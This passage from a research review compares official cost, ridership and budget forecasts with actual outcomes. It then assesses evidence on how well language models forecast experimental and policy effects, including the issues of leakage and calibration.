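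This pressure can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose an agency starts with 100 forecasts, of which 40 are too high, 40 are too low and 20 are about right. If complaints lead it to correct half of the low ones, 40 forecasts are still too high but only 20 are too low. OSHA's formaldehyde rule may be a real example. When OSHA made its forecast, it overlooked an existing substitute that went on to halve foundries' costs. Harrington and colleagues think someone would probably have caught the oversight if it had made the forecast too low instead of too high.

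### Do agencies understate costs to justify their rules?

Some critics, including the economist Robert Hahn, have argued that agencies have an interest in regulating and so make their rules look cheaper than they are. Harrington and colleagues reject this as an explanation for the errors they found at the EPA and OSHA, whose forecasts of total cost were too high much more often than too low. The White House comparison of 47 rules does not support the critics either. It has slightly more overestimates of cost than underestimates, and without appliance standards there are 12 of each.

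These results do not rule out the motive. An agency might try to understate costs and fail because firms object, or because other pressures push the estimate up by more. Fraas and colleagues left motives out of their review because they could not test them with the studies they had.

The critics' argument fits the evidence on benefits better. The White House report notes that public-choice theory, which assumes that officials, like everyone else, act partly in their own interest, would predict agencies' tendency to overestimate benefits. In the White House sample, neither the EPA nor OSHA ever underestimated a rule's benefits. Agencies may also find it easier to exaggerate benefits than to understate costs, because firms know more than the agency about their own costs but not about how many cancers a rule will prevent.

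The estimates may also miss for more innocent reasons. An agency may assume the worst about a hazard to protect people's health, or poor enforcement may keep a sound rule from achieving much. The retrospective studies can't separate these causes from deliberate exaggeration.

### Which errors better forecasting could remove

Analysts could have avoided many of these errors with information that was already available. When the EPA wrote its arsenic rule, companies were already pilot-testing an iron-based material that many water systems later used to remove arsenic. Car companies were working on low-emission paint before the EPA issued its rule. Congress had deregulated the railroads in 1980, a decade before the sulfur dioxide forecasts, so at least some of the fall in coal transport costs was foreseeable. Fraas and colleagues also recommend economic models that account for how firms make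 decisions, such as choosing one strategy for all their plants.

For fuel prices and unproven technology, better forecasting would mostly mean giving better ranges. The EPA usually relies on the main price forecast from the federal Energy Information Administration, which also publishes high and low scenarios. Using all three would have shown how much the cost of the renewable fuel rule depended on fuel prices, though the EPA still would not have known what those prices would be.

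Errors about technology are harder to correct because the EPA has made them in both directions. It ignored the iron-based material for removing arsenic, which worked, and counted on ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which did not become available on a commercial scale. Always including technologies still under development would have improved the arsenic forecast but not the ethanol one. Giving each technology a probability of success would have been more reasonable in both cases.

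Some errors were probably unavoidable. In 1986, analysts could have allowed for the chance that someone would find a cheaper refrigerant, but they could not have known which one or what it would cost. In 1988, they had no firm basis for assuming that governments would speed up the phase-out. When a forecast depends on changes like these, Fraas and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis after a few years.

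Better forecasting would do little to reduce errors caused by procedure. If an agency asks for a maximum cost, even a perfect forecaster will give a number that is usually too high. If the agency then changes the rule, an accurate forecast for the old version may be wrong for the new one. Harrington and colleagues propose that agencies publish a best estimate alongside any maximum that the law encourages, and revise their figures whenever they change the rule.

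## Do other official forecasts err the same way, and what has corrected them?

Governments usually underestimate the cost of public construction, whereas they tend to overestimate the cost of regulation. They overestimate the benefits of both. Budget forecasts are less biased but can still miss by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forecasters have tried several corrections, and the best evidence that any of them works comes from American transit projects.

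### Railways and other public works

*A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) compared forecasts for rail projects in eight American cities with the results. It used the forecasts that local officials had when they chose rail over less capital-intensive options. Only Washington's system carried more than half the predicted number of passengers, and it fell 28% short. Baltimore and Portland got somewhat less than half, and the rest got less than a third. Washington came closest partly because downtown employment grew by nearly 25% during a nine-year construction delay.

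Capital spending exceeded the forecast by 17% in Sacramento and by more than 150% in Washington. In four cities, inflation explained more than half of the overrun, almost always because construction ran late rather than because planners had assumed too little inflation. Running costs were slightly below forecast in Sacramento but about triple in Washington and Atlanta.

Planners had predicted population, downtown jobs and train speeds fairly well. Errors in these and the other inputs explained less than half of the ridership shortfall in every city except Buffalo. For nearly every project, the forecast error was larger than the difference between the options the city was comparing, so Pickrell thought it very unlikely that the cities would have chosen rail if the forecasts had been reliable.

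The transit industry reacted angrily. Simon's *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* quotes a trade association questioning the motives behind the government report that preceded Pickrell's article. Critics could reasonably object that the newest lines were judged too early. Sacramento's forecast, for example, was for 2000, but the latest ridership Pickrell could use was from 1990. The ten-year gap seems unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than two-thirds.

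*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) found errors in the same direction in a much larger set of public investments. The last column below, calculated from the paper's averages, gives the forecast benefit-cost ratio that a project with average errors would need to break even.

| | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefits ÷ forecast | Forecast ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
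| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

Dams had the largest cost overruns of the three. The paper's table gives their average ratio of actual to forecast cost as 1.96, although its text gives an overrun of 85%. Simpson's objection to averaging ratios does not apply to these figures, because the forecast is the denominator. In his example, a forecast of 100 with results of 50 or 150 gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, which average exactly 1. Selection is a bigger worry, since a project can enter the data only if someone recorded its costs and released them.

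### Why the cost error changes direction

The sponsor of a railway and the contractors who hope to build it both gain from a low cost forecast, because it helps the project win approval. Regulated firms tend to complain when a forecast of their costs is too low. Harrington and colleagues describe the relationship between sponsors and contractors as cooperative, and the one between regulators and firms as usually non-cooperative. They cite Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades. He reportedly understated costs to get projects started, then asked for more money when legislators were too committed to refuse.

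Federal subsidies gave American cities a similar incentive. Pickrell reports one city's forecasts for four transit options, including a busway that would cost $51 million a year in total and heavy rail in a tunnel that would cost $91 million, in 1988 dollars. After subsidies, the local government would pay $40 million for the busway or $46 million for the railway, so it would bear only $6 million of the $40 million difference in total cost. Federal taxpayers also covered at least two-thirds of the overruns on six of the eight projects he studied.

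Costs can come in above forecast even if everyone is honest. Suppose a planner chooses between two designs that would each really cost $100 million. The estimate for each is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million, so neither estimate is biased. The planner picks the design with the lower estimate, which will be $80 million three times in four. The average estimate for the chosen design is therefore $90 million, and the average overrun is $10 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it grows as the estimates become more uncertain.

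The contrast between construction and regulation has exceptions. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1972 study of federal water projects that found a tendency to overestimate construction costs. They also expect underestimates to be more common for regulatory programs that are really public investments, such as cleaning up toxic waste sites. They could not explain why new technology visibly lowers the cost of regulation but not of construction. One possible reason is that a regulated firm can usually switch to a cheaper method, while a builder has already committed to a design.

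Benefit forecasts are too high in both fields, perhaps because few people have a strong reason to challenge an optimistic forecast of passenger numbers or lives saved.

### Budget forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts revenue and spending for Congress and has no projects of its own to promote. It compares its forecasts with the results every year. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 were 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending. Neither error was larger than usual. Since the 1980s, the average size of its errors has been about 6% for revenue, 3% for spending and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit.

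High and low errors largely cancel out in the short run. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* reports that revenue projections were too high by an average of only 1.2% for the coming year, but 5.6% for the sixth year. Counting overestimates can mislead, as the deficit record shows. CBO's director, Swagel (2024), told Congress in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* that the agency had overestimated the deficit two-thirds of the time from 1985 to 2022. Yet CBO had calculated in 2019 that its deficit projections for the coming year were on average only 0.2% of GDP too high, presumably because the underestimates were larger.

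One of the largest errors was for 2023. In May 2022, CBO projected spending $564 billion too low and revenue $477 billion too high, so it underestimated the deficit by 3.9% of GDP. It had expected three-month Treasury bills to pay an average of 1.8% in 2023, but they paid 4.8%. Interest rates and inflation added about $170 billion to the government's interest costs. Changes to student loans and the response to bank failures added another $185 billion to spending. CBO also underestimated the 2024 deficit, by 1.1% of GDP (CBO, 2025).

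Some of these misses reflect later policy changes rather than forecasting errors. CBO generally assumes that current policies will continue, so it did not try to predict the tariff increases of 2025. Those increases account for about half of the error in its January 2025 revenue projection.

An accurate forecast of the whole budget is also weak evidence that forecasts of new policies will be accurate. CBO's forecast of 2025 Social Security spending was within about $1 billion of the actual total of almost $1.6 trillion, but that program changes slowly. New tax credits have been much harder to predict. Congress's tax staff expected a pandemic credit for employers to have no budgetary effect in 2023, but it cost about $120 billion that year. In early 2024, CBO added about $400 billion to its ten-year deficit forecast because of developments affecting energy tax provisions, many of which came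 from a 2022 law. The largest part of that increase came from a vehicle emissions rule that the EPA had since proposed.

### Correcting a forecast with past errors

Reference class forecasting adjusts a new estimate by the errors in earlier estimates for similar projects. For example, a city that expects a new rail line to cost $1 billion would adjust that figure by how far off the estimates for similar lines were. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why planners are too optimistic.

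1. The city chooses a reference class, such as ten completed urban rail lines.
2. It divides each line's actual cost by its forecast cost. Suppose the results are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.2. I.e., one line came in 10% under its forecast, and one cost more than twice as much.
3. It decides how much risk of an overrun to accept and multiplies its own forecast by the matching ratio.

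These invented ratios average 1.40, the same as the average for rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, so the city should expect to spend $1.4 billion. If it wants a margin that would have covered the overruns on eight of the ten earlier lines, it should set aside $1.6 billion. The city can calculate both figures without knowing why the earlier forecasts were wrong.

Flyvbjerg and Bester report that Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory. British transport guidance from 2004 recommended adding 40% to a rail project's cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 20%. The Treasury's broader guidance on "optimism bias" starts with a large addition and lets the project team reduce it as they deal with specific risks. For unusual civil engineering projects, the addition to capital cost starts at 66% and can fall to 6%.

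The Treasury's percentages came from a 2002 review of 50 large projects, which included few of each type. Letting the team reduce its own uplift gives a lot of influence to the people whose optimism the uplift is meant to correct. A fixed uplift is easy to evade too. If the uplift is 40%, a sponsor who wants a final figure of $1 billion can submit an estimate of $714 million. And if contractors know that the budget includes an allowance for overruns, they have less reason to keep costs down.

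Choosing the reference class takes judgment, and a different class can give a different answer. Flyvbjerg developed the method for public works, so his and Bester's support for it is not independent evidence that it works.

The method would help less with regulation. The solvent rule has no trading scheme, and agencies have overestimated the unit costs of rules without one about as often as they have underestimated them. A reference class would therefore justify a wide range but hardly any increase in the estimate.

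### Publishing a range

Pickrell wanted planners to publish a range of likely ridership instead of a single number. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, American agencies should formally analyze uncertainty when a rule's annual effects exceed $1 billion, but they can do much less for smaller rules.

A forecast range is useful only if its width reflects how wrong similar forecasts have been. CBO (2023) calculates the spread that contains the middle two-thirds of past errors in its economic forecasts. Using the spread of expert opinion instead can be badly misleading. Of the more than 30 professional forecasters who gave predictions in May 2022, almost none expected interest rates to rise as far as they did.

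There is little evidence on whether agencies' ranges for regulations are wide enough, and nobody seems to have collected enough of these ranges to measure their calibration. For the sulfur dioxide program, the EPA's range for the first phase contained the later estimate of the cost, but the consultants' entire range for the second phase was too high. Even a wide range is biased if the agency centers it on a biased estimate.

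### Planning the evaluation in advance

American transit forecasts have improved since Pickrell's study. Sponsors of large projects that receive federal grants must plan how they will collect data on the results. They gather the first data before construction starts, and they usually complete a "before and after" study within about five years of opening. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) then combines these studies. GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, put the results of four FTA reviews on a common scale:

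| FTA review | Projects with cost within 10% of forecast | Projects with ridership within 20% of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0% | 0% |
| 2003 | 57% | 32% |
| 2007 | 67% | 11% |
| 2020 | 86% | 48% |

Cost forecasts have improved a lot. According to FTA's *Predicted vs Actual Impacts of CIG Projects 2020* (2020), the agency and project sponsors applied many lessons from the earlier reviews. FTA also built a database of actual costs for 54 projects and hired outside contractors to look for risks in each new estimate. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much the reviews contributed.

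GAO's figures start from the forecast at the time of the federal grant, while Pickrell used the earlier forecast that led officials to choose rail. A city could still choose a project based on a bad estimate and correct it before the grant. Some of the improvement may also come from larger allowances for overruns. FTA asked Seattle to raise its tunneling estimate, add contingency funds and delay its planned opening date. The line opened 13 months early. Seattle and Charlotte, the two most recent projects with completed studies, came in 14% and 9% below their cost forecasts, partly because they did not need all their contingency funds.

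Ridership forecasts were still too high. Both cities had about 30% fewer passengers than predicted, which their transit agencies blamed on overly optimistic assumptions in their travel models. In 2013, FTA stopped requiring 20-year ridership forecasts and introduced a standard forecasting tool based on national data. When GAO published its report, FTA had not yet evaluated the tool's predictions, and the pandemic will make that harder.

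A correction can also go out of date. In transit, an uplift based on the projects in the 1990 review would be far too large for projects like those in the 2020 review.

### Why reviews of regulations measured so little

Every US president since the 1970s has issued or kept orders requiring economic analysis of regulations, and several of those orders also called for reviews of existing rules. The reviews have produced few measurements of forecast accuracy. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) attributes this partly to how governments set up the reviews. The agency that issued a rule usually reviews it, one rule at a time, and checks whether it is obsolete or could cost less, not whether the forecast was right.

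This arrangement makes sense for fixing a single rule, because the issuing agency often has the best data on the rule and the legal power to change it. But it is a poor way to learn about forecasting. If a review found that the solvent rule had cost $12.5 million instead of the predicted $20 million, the agency could not tell from that one case whether it regularly overlooks cheaper cleaners or had been unlucky. It would need to compare many rules, including rules from other agencies that use the same methods.

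Wiener and Bennear therefore propose choosing reviewers from a wider range of institutions, depending on the purpose of the review. The issuing agency could still look for savings in its own rules. Other bodies might be better placed to study how several rules together affect one industry, or to test methods for forecasting both benefits and costs across agencies. The FTA reviews are a partial model because the FTA, which funds the projects, combines results from many sponsors.

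More evaluation alone would not be enough. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) points out that Europe and the United States already have many studies of how environmental programs performed. Most of the evidence on the impact analyses themselves comes from checking what the documents contain. One such study of 48 American analyses from 1996 to 1999 found that only 29% calculated net benefits. Omitting net benefits is a serious defect, but an analysis could include every required calculation and still get the cost wrong by half.

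### What an AI forecaster would have to beat

Beating a sponsor's original estimate would be weak evidence of an AI's forecasting skill. If a rail line forecast at $1 billion ends up costing $1.4 billion, an AI forecast of $1.25 billion is closer than the sponsor's, but raising the sponsor's figure by the average past overrun would have been closer still. A fair test would compare the AI with that correction, with both using only information available on the same date.

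An AI would have to meet a higher standard where official forecasters have already improved. For the cost of American transit projects at the grant stage, it would have to beat official forecasts that were within 10% for 86% of projects. Official ridership forecasts leave more room for improvement. For the federal budget, the AI would need average errors below 6% for the coming year's revenue and below 3% for spending. CBO also compares its economic forecasts with the administration's and with an average of about 50 private forecasts, and an AI's forecasts should be compared in the same way.

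An AI would have a much weaker record to beat in regulation, where only about three in ten cost forecasts have come within 25% of the result. But an improvement would be hard to detect. If an AI got four in ten within that margin, a standard statistical test would need about 170 rules to have an 80% chance of distinguishing its record from three in ten. OMB's 2005 comparison had later evidence on costs for 40 rules.

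## How well can AI forecast the effects of a policy?

Language models forecast the results of social science experiments better than simple rules of thumb, and probably about as well as people. Researchers have tested them much less on actual policies, and in the tests closest to regulation, the models forecast something easier than a rule's total cost.

### Predicting experiments from their plans

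Economists often register a plan before running an experiment, stating what they will do, to whom, and what they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six language models without web access or other tools and asked them to predict the results. In one case, they had to predict by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. Other studies dealt with tutoring software, job seekers and racial discrimination in nursing homes.

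Language models also wrote the questions, using only the plans. They produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. After further checks, Vivalt kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers, about one in ten. The discarded questions may have been harder on average, for example if researchers stopped reporting outcomes that gave confusing results.

Vivalt measures errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ on an outcome. Suppose students' test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a model predicts that a tutoring program will raise scores by 3 points and the program raises them by 5, the error is 2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. This unit lets Vivalt average errors about test scores with errors about water use.

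There are several ways to average them. Suppose a model forecasts the effects of five programs and misses four of them by 0.05 standard deviations and the fifth by 0.30:

- The median error is 0.05.
- The mean error is (4 × 0.05 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.10.
- The mean squared error is (4 × 0.05² + 0.30²) / 5 = 0.02.

The one bad forecast accounts for 90% of the mean squared error, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

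GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, had almost exactly these scores. It forecast 862 results from 21 papers, which Vivalt compared with two simple rules:

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | – | 0.040 |

The median error of 0.053 was small, but so were the effects. A forecaster who always predicts no effect makes errors as large as the effects themselves, so that forecaster's mean squared error of 0.040 implies a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations (the square root of 0.040). By the same calculation, Astra's typical error was about 0.15, nearly three-quarters as large. Some of that error came from the experiments, because an experiment with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely.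 This noise accounted for about two-fifths of Astra's squared error where Vivalt could estimate it.

The average effect in the other papers is also a weak benchmark, since it means using a study of nursing homes to help predict the result of one about electricity use. A better benchmark would be the average result of earlier studies of the same intervention, which is close to reference class forecasting. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of development studies, such as those on how cash transfers affect school enrollment. The mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the older studies had larger effects, and after Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035. The remaining difference from Astra could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two methods were tested on different studies. It is therefore unclear whether Astra would beat a well-chosen reference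 class. Telling the models to construct a reference class themselves did not consistently improve their forecasts.

The models estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each one for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results, and Vivalt could not rule out a true rate of 80% for any of the five. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained only 65%. When a model gave a wider range, its forecast also tended to be further from the result.

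### Could the models have known the results?

A test like this does not measure forecasting ability if the model has already seen the results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen: the results may be in the model's training data, or the material it receives with the question may contain information from after the forecast date.

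To deal with the first, Vivalt tested each model only on papers that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026, so its test papers start in May. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have cutoffs in January, so theirs start in February.

Researchers often talk about their findings before publishing them, so a paper's publication date alone can't rule out leaks. Vivalt searched for results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, program reports and news stories, and dropped the whole paper if any of its results might have been public. Vivalt excluded one paper because an author had described a finding to the press, even though the author hadn't mentioned the experiment and could have been talking about a different study. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the final set of papers but did recognize some results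 from papers Vivalt had already excluded, so this check could apparently catch at least some leaks.

The older models provide further evidence that Astra's accuracy did not come from leaked results. The training data for Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025, nine months before the first of the 21 papers that Astra forecast, yet its mean squared error on those papers was 0.023, almost as low as Astra's 0.021. The gap should have been larger if Astra had relied on leaked results. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half of the sample, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

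The second kind of leakage is harder to exclude, because some plans contained early findings. The plan for the nursing home study reported a pilot in which responses to Black and white applicants differed by 11 to 20 percentage points. That study supplied 275 of Astra's 862 questions, and a Brazilian study of newspaper subscriptions, whose plan also included pilot results, supplied another 319. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, so these two do not dominate the mean squared error. Without them and a third paper that had pilot results, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

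The 862 questions therefore amount to a much smaller sample, effectively closer to 21 cases. Two papers contributed more than two-thirds of the questions, and a few papers whose results Astra forecast badly account for much of the error. Astra's mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper was left out, but another 21 papers could contain more of these failures, or none.

### How well people forecast experiments

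Vivalt did not ask people to predict the same results, so we can't tell from the study whether the models were better than human experts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides the best evidence on human forecasts. It examines all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where researchers collect predictions about their own studies. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

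The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but people overestimated the size of the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate. An agency that asks a few confident specialists could therefore get less accurate forecasts than one that averages the forecasts of many people.

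*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioral scientists' predictions were consistently no better than those of simple models, and often worse. These scientists too overestimated how well interventions would work. If this is right, an AI model could match the experts without being very accurate.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with people. It covers 70 survey experiments with nearly 120,000 American participants. Most of the experiments tested how a message or a piece of information changed people's answers. The researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond under each condition, rather than asking it for a forecast. They used the difference between the simulated answers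 as the predicted effect.

These predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predictions and the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's cutoff. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on a single large experiment in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* and found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

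Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still be the wrong size. If three leaflets raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every forecast is double the result. GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. That error would matter little to a health department choosing among leaflets, but it could reverse the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis. If the solvent rule's benefits were half the forecast, its costs would far exceed them.

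Forecasts from newer models seem less exaggerated. Vivalt fitted a line through forecasts and results, much as Simpson did for regulatory costs, and found a slope of 0.86 for Astra. So when Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 standard deviations larger than for another, the actual difference averaged about 0.09. The improvement may come from the newer models or from asking them for the effect directly instead of having them simulate participants, and no comparison separates the two explanations. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differed.

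### Forecasting world events

AI systems have a longer public record on questions about future events, such as elections or economic statistics. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the answers can't have leaked into the training data, because the questions concern events that have not happened yet.

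In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent information before forecasting. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

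The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval.

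Another criticism of ForecastBench is more relevant to policy. Its market questions give forecasters the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that no forecaster had reliably beaten that price, after adjusting for the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price. Nobody runs a betting market on the cost of a typical regulation, so an AI forecasting that cost would have no market price to start from.

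Predicting an event is also different from predicting a policy's effect. A forecaster can correctly predict next year's factory emissions without knowing how much a new rule will change them.

### Tests on actual policies

Two of Vivalt's 36 papers study actual restrictions, one on school phone bans and the other on rules against buying sugary drinks with federal food benefits. Both used difference-in-differences instead of a randomized experiment. The phone paper contributed 35 questions and the drinks paper 14, and only the drinks paper was recent enough for Astra. Two policies are too few to tell whether the models forecast policies as well as they forecast experiments.

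*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' forecasts of how five rule changes would affect activity on Weibo, a Chinese social network that lets users attach corrective notes to other people's posts. Between 2023 and 2025, Weibo changed who could write notes, how it displayed them and what it paid for them. The researchers gave the models the text of each change and up to 90 days of earlier data. They asked whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same. They defined the correct answer by comparing actual activity with a projection of the earlier trend, and counted any difference of up to 20% as no change. They asked about both the first two weeks and days 29 to 90, for a total of 40 questions.

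| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 51.7% |
| 12 people familiar with the system (average) | 50.0% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 39.2% |

Astra's lead over the human forecasters is worth taking seriously because they had the same material, but it rests on only five rule changes. Each change accounts for eight questions, so doing unusually well on one change could raise a forecaster's score by up to 20 percentage points. The researchers also averaged the 12 people's scores instead of scoring a combined forecast, which usually beats a typical individual's. All five changes took place before Astra's knowledge cutoff, and the study does not describe any screening for leakage. The exact activity counts are unlikely to have been in the training data, because Fan and colleagues compiled them from Weibo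 posts, but the training data could have included discussion of how the changes had worked out.

The correct answers may not measure the effects of the rules either. One of the five changes only updated the published description of how the system worked, and the researchers could not confirm when it took effect. Activity then fell on five of the eight questions about it. Something else probably caused most of that fall. If so, a forecaster had to predict an unrelated trend to be marked correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show what the policies caused.

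They also tried to forecast daily activity, using language models to set the assumptions of a computer simulation of Weibo users. The forecasts were poor, even though the simulation could use data from the first 10 or 30 days after each change. Their average correlations with later activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, depending on the model and the measure. Some of the error may come from the simulation, but Astra, which had successfully predicted the direction of changes, did not do the same for their size and timing. An agency estimating a rule's cost usually knows the direction already and needs to estimate the size.

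Pension enrollment in China looks closer to an ordinary policy question. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict whether people without a regular employer would join a voluntary pension scheme, and which one. Its inputs included a person's income, household and local pension rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on people from the same survey who were left out of its training data, and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys.

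Despite its title, the study tests how well a model predicts pension enrollment under existing rules, not how people respond when a policy changes. All the surveys date from 2017 to 2019, and the model's inputs included whether a person had participated before and for how many years. Someone who has paid into a pension for ten years will probably keep paying, so this history helps to predict enrollment, but it does not show how many people would leave if the minimum contribution rose by a fifth. Li and colleagues suggest using the model for such questions, but testing it on them would require data from before and after a rule change.

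In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict who a policy will affect, whether it will help or harm them, and whether a bill will pass. For the test, they built PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 laws, regulations and other government policies on AI. A small model that they trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 out of 1 at predicting benefit and harm, compared with 0.68 or less for larger models without that training.

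These scores mostly measure agreement with judgments about policies, because nobody had measured what the policies did. Some of the reference answers came from a language model that read expert analyses and noted which groups the experts thought would gain or lose. Others came from researchers who investigated individual cases, or from automatic rules. If the experts were wrong about a policy, a model that made the same mistake would still be scored as correct. In one example, the material already mentioned the chipmaker Nvidia's $30 million contribution to a government computing program, and the model then predicted that the program would benefit Nvidia. Le and colleagues call this an assessment in hindsight, not a forecast.

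Whether a bill passed can be checked objectively, and the models were less impressive at predicting it. A rule based only on whether a bill came from the US Congress scored 0.86, while a model given the bill's text scored 0.80. Adding news of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89.

PolicyCast also provides evidence against having a separate AI agent play each affected party, an approach that might appeal to regulators. For all three models that Le and colleagues tried, predictions of benefit and harm were worse when a separate agent answered for each group than when one model considered all the groups together. Letting the agents talk to each other did not consistently help. The three models are old by current standards, so newer ones might do better.

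### From an experiment to a regulation's total cost

None of these studies compares an AI forecast with a regulation's actual cost. The closest successful test, Vivalt's, involved an easier task.

Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used some form of random assignment. Their control groups showed what would have happened without the treatment, so the forecaster only had to predict the difference between the groups. An agency also has to forecast what would happen without the policy, which may mean extending past trends. According to Xu and colleagues, current evidence does not establish that language models extend numerical trends better than specialized statistical models do.

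The experimenters also decided what the treatment would be. A plan might specify a tutoring program and which students would receive it, and Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A rule such as the cap on solvent emissions lets firms choose how to comply, and some of their options may not exist yet when the agency makes its forecast.

Most of the experiments affect too few people to change the surrounding market. Paying a few hundred factories to try a new cleaner would probably not affect its price. Requiring an entire industry to cut emissions could raise the cleaner's price at first, because demand would jump, and lower it later as producers expanded. Firms might also move production or sell different products. Because these responses can take years, even a perfect forecast of a short experiment's result would miss most of them.

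Total cost is also the product of several uncertain quantities. If a model overestimates both the number of solvent plants and the cost per plant by 20%, its total will be 44% too high, well outside the 25% margin for an accurate forecast. Vivalt's scores cover one effect at a time, so they do not show how errors would combine in such a calculation.

The missing test would be hard to run because the best-studied regulations are the ones whose results are most likely to be in a model's training data. A current model asked to forecast the 1999 price of a sulfur dioxide allowance would probably give a figure near $150, since its training data almost certainly include articles reporting that price. Telling it to ignore everything after 1990 would not reliably solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims that AI beats superforecasters on questions with known answers, partly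 for this reason.

A fair test needs rules whose costs became known only after the model's training cutoff. Few rules qualify, because retrospective studies are rare and slow to appear. More would qualify if researchers tested an older model. GPT-3.5, one of the models in the PolicyCast study, has a cutoff of September 2021, so they could use any retrospective study whose findings first appeared after that. But the result would be weak evidence about current models. In the experiment that Lippert and colleagues examined, GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results, while those of its successor, GPT-4, correlated with them as well as the experts' did.

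## Would AI correct the known errors or repeat them?

An AI forecaster would probably correct errors that come from overlooking public information, such as a cheaper technology already in trials, but repeat errors that come from the question the agency asks or the figures it supplies. Both judgments rest mostly on experiments with other tasks, because nobody seems to have compared AI forecasts with the actual costs of a set of regulations.

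### Six causes of error

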